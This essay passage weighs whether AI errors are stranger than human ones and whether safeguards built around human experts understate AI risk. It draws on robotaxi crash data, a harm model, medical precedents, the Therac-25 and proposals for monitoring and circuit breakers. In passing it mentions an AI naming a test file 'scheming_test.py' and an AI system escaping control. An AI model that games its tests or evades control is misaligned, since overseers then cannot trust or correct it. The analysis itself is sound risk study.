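Strange failures attract attention, so collections of AI accidents make AI errors look stranger than they are on the whole. Teoh and colleagues point out that the Tempe and San Francisco crashes shut down both companies' programmes but may not be representative. In the areas they studied, human drivers had 18,723 police-reported crashes involving pedestrians over four years, and presumably few of them made national news.

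Crashes by human drivers often go unrecorded. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that police never heard about more than half of US crashes in 2019, including about a third of those that caused injuries. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, reported even minor scrapes, and 78% of the 736 incidents the researchers reviewed were too minor for a reasonable person to report. Comparing the raw numbers would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

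Other biases favour the companies, which write the accounts. Jang used a language model to sort these accounts and checked its answers against other information on the same forms. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang attributes this to the companies' wording. In at least 46% of the crashes where the form named a police agency, the written account didn't mention police involvement.

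Accounts of an accident sometimes omit the most important fact. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its permits partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after. Press coverage can add errors. Luu, a software engineer, read the law firm's report on Cruise's conduct and five news stories about it, and suspected that four of the stories were written by people who had not read the report.

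After the insurance institute's study came out, the head of a US association of highway safety officials said people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles instead of "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. That is good advice for judging how safe robotaxis are. But a detailed investigation of one accident revealed something crash totals would never have shown, that Uber's software discarded its record of a woman's movements whenever it relabelled her.

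The records we have probably contain too many spectacular failures and too few errors that are hard to notice. The mathematicians' sign error was found because people know to look for wrong signs, and the invented cases were found because an opponent tried to read them. A strange mistake in work that nobody contests, such as an internal report or working code, may never be recorded, so we can't tell from the records how many of the unnoticed errors are alien.

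## Does it follow that human precedents understate the risk?

Accident records cover only some of the ways AI systems can fail, so people who estimate the risk from AI also rely on precedents of unintended harm. If AI errors are stranger than human ones, these cases may make AI look safer than it is. The argument has four steps:

1. Most of the precedents are cases in which human experts caused harm.
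2. Other people could recognise the experts' errors, so safeguards caught many of them.
3. AI errors are harder to recognise.
4. The same safeguards will therefore catch a smaller share of AI errors, and the precedents understate the risk.

The last step also requires assuming that AI errors are not enough rarer or less serious than human errors to offset the lower share that gets caught.

### How much harm gets through

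A simple model keeps these factors apart:

harm let through = decisions × error rate × share not caught × severity

Suppose people make 10 errors in every 1,000 decisions and safeguards catch 90% of them, leaving 1 uncaught. Suppose an AI system makes 3 errors in the same number of decisions, but safeguards catch only 60% of them, leaving an average of 1.2. If the errors are equally severe, the AI does slightly more harm than people even though it makes less than a third as many errors. These figures are invented, and small changes to them would reverse the result.

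| Case | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Share caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90% | 1.0 |
| AI system | 3 | 60% | 1.2 |
| AI system with better checks | 3 | 70% | 0.9 |
| AI system that errs less often | 2 | 60% | 0.8 |
| People with worse checks | 10 | 80% | 2.0 |

The AI becomes safer than people once safeguards catch more than two thirds of its errors, or once its average error does less than five sixths as much damage as a human one. The number of decisions can matter more than either. If AI is so cheap that people use it for ten times as many decisions, 12 of its errors get past the safeguards for every human error that would have, though the extra decisions may also do some good.

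An AI can be safer than people even when human precedents understate its risk. Suppose an analyst measures the AI's error rate in tests and assumes that safeguards will catch the same share of its errors as they do of people's. For the AI that makes 3 errors per 1,000 decisions, the analyst would predict that 0.3 get through, when the true figure is 1.2. For an AI that makes 1 error per 1,000, the prediction would be 0.1 and the true figure 0.4. Both estimates are four times too low, yet the second AI lets through less than half as many errors as people do. An analyst who assumed that it would do as much harm as people do would overestimate its risk. The argument therefore works best against someone who expects the AI to make fewer errors and the old safeguards to catch them as well as they catch people's.

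The model gives only an average, and faults shared by many copies of a system affect the worst case much more than the average. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance per year of a serious drug-dosing failure. On average, 10 hospitals fail each year. If they fail independently, more than 20 will almost never fail in the same year. If they all run the same system and always fail together, all 1,000 fail in one year out of 100, and none fail in the other 99.

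The average is still 10 hospitals a year, but other hospitals can take in the patients of 10 failed hospitals, not those of 1,000. A good record would also be less reassuring, because if failures always happen together, there is an 82% chance that the first 20 years pass without any.

### Errors that experts missed for years

Human errors are not always recognisable either. Doctors took about 12 years to work out that oxygen was blinding premature babies, according to *The Lesson of Retrolental Fibroplasia* (1977) by Silverman, a paediatrician who worked on the problem. They proposed more than 50 causes but tested only four in prospective clinical trials. They could not even agree whether the babies' eyes were getting too much oxygen or too little. Observations of 142 babies in Australia and England pointed to too much, while observations of 479 babies in Paris pointed to too little.

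Doctors at Silverman's own hospital gave a hormone called ACTH to 31 babies with early signs of the disease, and 25 went home with normal eyes. At another New York hospital, six of seven babies who did not receive ACTH went blind. The hormone looked like a cure until the doctors ran a randomised trial, in which about a third of the treated babies went blind, compared with a fifth of the untreated babies. More of the treated babies also died. Later observations showed that about three quarters of babies with early signs recover without treatment.

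Colleagues resisted the right explanation too. HeraldNet's *Too much oxygen for preemies can be blinding* reports that when the eye doctor Arnall Patz wanted to test whether oxygen was to blame, he got a curt reply that there was "nothing scientific" about the idea. He went ahead with a donor's money and found the disease in 7 of 28 babies on high oxygen and none of 37 on low. Patz told Silverman that some nurses were so sure the low-oxygen babies would die that they turned the oxygen on at night. *NeOProM* (Askie, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 2011) reports that the disease had blinded about 10,000 babies by 1954.

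The large trial that settled the question then left doctors open to the opposite error. It enrolled only babies who had survived 48 hours, although most deaths among premature babies came before then. It therefore could not show whether restricting oxygen from birth would kill some of them. The later estimate of 16 deaths for each child whose sight was saved comes from comparing death rates with their earlier trend. Silverman points out that hospitals had started using some dangerous new medicines at the same time, so restricted oxygen may not explain all of those deaths.

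The hormone drug diethylstilbestrol (DES) did harm for even longer. Two Harvard doctors, George and Olive Smith, thought that low oestrogen caused miscarriages and that DES would prevent them. Their supporting study was neither randomised nor blinded, as *Maternal exposure to diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy and increased breast cancer risk* explains. A 1953 trial found no benefit, but the theory was so popular that doctors overlooked the result, according to *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter*.

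US doctors kept prescribing DES in pregnancy until the early 1970s, when a rare vaginal cancer appeared in some of the daughters. *Long-term cancer risk in women given diethylstilbestrol (DES) during pregnancy* cites an estimate that two million US women took it. *Are the Effects of DES Over?* reports that Charles Dodds, the chemist who first made the drug, had suggested that it might cause cancer. Neither his warning nor a negative trial stopped doctors from prescribing it.

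These cases can't show how often safeguards catch human errors, because they are a biased sample. They leave out harms that nobody traced to their cause and most errors that were caught in time, since those did no harm and seldom became famous. The model's figure of 90% could be far too high for errors like these. If it is, AI's disadvantage is smaller than the model implies, but only because human experts are a greater risk than it assumes.

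In both cases, many doctors also made the same error without sharing any software, but each doctor could still depart from the accepted theory, and some did. Because treatment varied between hospitals, researchers had groups of patients to compare. They would not have those groups if every hospital followed one AI system's advice.

The second step holds only in that people could understand these errors once they knew the cause. Doctors could then apply the lesson elsewhere, for example by insisting on randomised trials. It is less clear whether people can draw such general lessons from AI errors, since training can remove one fault without showing where the next one is.

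### Are AI errors harder to catch?

The third step has some support, but nobody seems to have measured how often people catch alien errors compared with equally serious human ones. Some alien errors, such as invented legal cases, are easy to catch once reviewers know to look for them.

The best support comes from systems that give right answers for bad reasons. In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell describes a network that classified skin lesions very accurately. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers were more common in its training pictures of malignant lesions. Someone who checked its answers on similar pictures would find few mistakes, and so have little reason to suspect it would fail at a clinic where doctors used rulers differently.

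A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had a similar fault. The tool, made by the medical records software company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In old records this revealed the diagnosis, but in a hospital the tool had to predict sepsis before a doctor diagnosed it.

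A doctor could not have made the tool's error, because a doctor at the bedside can't see a prescription that hasn't been written yet. The developers' error was much more ordinary, since they had let the answer leak into the test. Checking predictions one at a time would not have revealed the error, but comparing them with new patients' outcomes did. The two examples suggest that step 3 is right about reviewers who read one output at a time, but less right about those who measure results.

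### A nearer precedent

People can base their estimates on past software instead of human experts, and past software has made errors at least as strange as those of current AI systems. The best-documented case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, although only eleven of the machines had been installed. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstruct what happened.

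At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays, saw that she needed "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and for most of that time it did not register her changes. The machine therefore combined settings for two different treatments. It delivered perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of radiation dose) to a small area instead of the prescribed 180, while its screen indicated that the patient had received too little. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later.

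No radiographer would give someone a hundred times the right dose because of quickly correcting a mistyped letter. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and one reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The clinic put the machine back into use, and three weeks after the first accident the same operator made the same correction while treating another patient, who also died. She and the clinic's physicist then practised until they could type fast enough to trigger the fault at will.

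Fixing this fault would not have made the machine safe, because a different one caused the last accident. Leveson and Turner conclude that "there is always another software bug." In the last accident, the fault was in a counter that the software used to tell whether it still had to check the position of a part. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th increment returned it to zero, which the software treated as "no check needed." At a hospital in Yakima, Washington, the operator happened to give a command at that moment, and the machine turned on the full beam with the part in the wrong place.

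The case also shows how numbers can falsely reassure people. After an earlier accident, the manufacturer redesigned a switch and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000, although it had never established that the switch had caused the accident. When a Yakima patient developed strange burns a few months later, the hospital staff did not suspect an overdose, partly because of that figure.

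Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reports that in every software accident she had studied, someone had used a risk calculation to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. She recommends designing for the worst case instead. Her example is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases decisions on verifiable evidence and doesn't allow estimates of future probabilities. Before the programme, the navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the 54 years after it began, the navy lost none of the submarines it covered. Her objection is also fair when applied to the harm model, because people may invent a figure for the share of AI errors that safeguards catch and then trust it. The model is therefore useful for seeing what matters, but not for forecasting.

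Someone who uses the Therac-25 as a precedent already expects errors that no human expert would make, and expects experts to deny them. The argument that precedents understate the risk is much weaker against that person than against someone who thinks only of misguided doctors. But the Therac-25 may be too mild a precedent. Investigators could read its software and eventually find the faulty steps, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers that nobody can read in that way. The Therac-25's faults also affected only eleven machines, while a neural network's faults can affect millions of users.

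The case is also unusual because it involved a coding error. Leveson and Turner note that most accidents involving computers come instead from flawed requirements, such as a situation the designers forgot. Uber's software, for example, wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In such cases the machine's strange behaviour starts with a familiar kind of human oversight, so precedents from human experts are a better guide.

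### Safeguards that don't depend on recognition

An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same typing fault but injured nobody. At the University of Chicago, its fuses sometimes blew three times a week when a new class of students began to use it. The physicist there found that the students' unusual ways of editing had triggered the fault. Each time, separate protective circuits had prevented the beam from turning on, although nobody knew the fault existed. The designers of the Therac-25 left out some of this hardware because they trusted the software to do the same job.

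This is a counterexample to the fourth step. A reviewer has to recognise an error to stop it, but a circuit that responds to a dangerous beam works whatever the cause. Alien errors make human review less effective, but they need not affect safeguards like the circuit.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI safety to rest largely on safeguards of the second kind. They see AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, which people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't expect people to approve every AI decision, because reviewers would either become rubber stamps or lose out to competitors who skipped the checks. They propose:

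- audits before and during use, and monitoring that alerts people when a system departs from its expected behaviour
- fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers, which stop it at a set limit
- access only to the data and tools a system needs for its task
- actions that people can reverse

Regulators introduced circuit breakers in share trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. The breakers halt trading without anyone having to work out what a program did wrong.

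These methods require someone to define the dangerous state in advance. That is easy for a radiation dose or a share price, but much harder for legal advice, medical notes or safety research, where the output is text and a harmful version can look like a good one. For example, no limit or fuse would have stopped an AI from naming a test file "scheming_test.py".

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on incentives. They think that developers and the organisations that use AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, and that the market will often give them enough reason to, with regulation filling the gaps. For example, Waymo, the self-driving car company with the best safety record, did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit failed. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media companies faced less pressure, because it is hard to show that a recommendation algorithm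 caused a particular harm. Companies would also face less pressure over AI errors that nobody recognises, so the third step of the argument weakens this safeguard too.

They also argue that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. This caution would keep out a system that fails often, but not necessarily one like the Go program KataGo, which played superbly for years before anyone exploited its weakness.

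They give three reasons their optimism might be wrong. Competition might push companies to cut corners. One company might be so powerful that its failure does enormous damage, for example if an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device destroys people's data. And an AI system run by a little-known company might escape control. The second is the worst case from the hospital example, and they would address it by avoiding such concentration.

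In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan develop the idea of resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their precedent is cybersecurity. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, companies improved their software and paid people to report weaknesses, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. The essay is more about deliberate misuse than accidents. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the transition was painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites. Since society adapted after the damage in this case, the precedent is reassuring about AI only if the damage AI causes is limited.

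Critics dispute their choice of precedents. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the job market may change slowly but thinks AI could transform what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. If so, electricity and the internet may be the wrong comparisons, and society's adaptation to them would be little evidence of how it will adapt to AI. But this objection is about how large the changes will be, and a technology with unprecedented effects can still make errors that a circuit breaker would stop.

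### What machines make easier to correct

Engineers can log everything an AI system does, replay the situation in which it failed, test it on thousands of cases and correct every copy. None of this is possible with doctors. It took a year-long trial with nearly 800 babies to find out whether routine oxygen caused blindness, and doctors kept prescribing DES for almost two decades after a trial found no benefit.

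Each advantage has limits. Logs would have helped with the Therac-25, whose users asked for a printed record of what the machine did and were told it lacked the memory. Leveson notes that such records are now common, but that some industries collect too much data to find problems before a serious accident.

Testing reveals only the failures that testers can identify. Suppose someone in the 1940s had trained an AI on doctors' decisions about premature babies. It would have learned to give plenty of oxygen, and it would have passed a test that compared its decisions with those of other doctors. Testers also miss simple things. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently hadn't expected people to have.

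Correction can also leave the most dangerous errors untouched. In the invented example, the AI makes 3 errors per 1,000 decisions, and safeguards catch 1.8 of them. If developers fix exactly the errors that reviewers report, the error rate falls from 3 to 1.2. This looks like a big improvement, but safeguards still miss 1.2 errors per 1,000 decisions, as they did before. To reduce that number, developers have to look for errors that reviewers missed, for example by following up what happened to patients or customers.

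Schneier and Sanders think AI mistakes differ from human ones in their "weirdness", not their frequency or severity, and that people need new safeguards as well as old ones. One new safeguard is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different ways and combine the answers. A person would find such repeated questioning too annoying to put up with. They also suggest using AI only for decisions that suit its actual abilities, much as organisations avoid giving important decisions to people who behave erratically.

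Their position overlaps with Narayanan and Kapoor's. Both pairs expect people to design safeguards for AI, and neither thinks human review is enough. Mitchell also combines the two views. She calls AI errors "bizarre and unpredictable", yet takes seriously the idea that AI is a tool society could regulate much as it regulates medical devices or cars.

They differ mainly over how many of the existing safeguards will carry over. That probably varies between uses of AI. Where engineers can measure the harm directly and stop it, as with radiation, it matters little how strange an error is, and industrial precedents are a reasonable guide. A risk estimate based on human experts is more likely to be too low in fields such as law or research, where safety depends on someone reading the work and noticing what is wrong.
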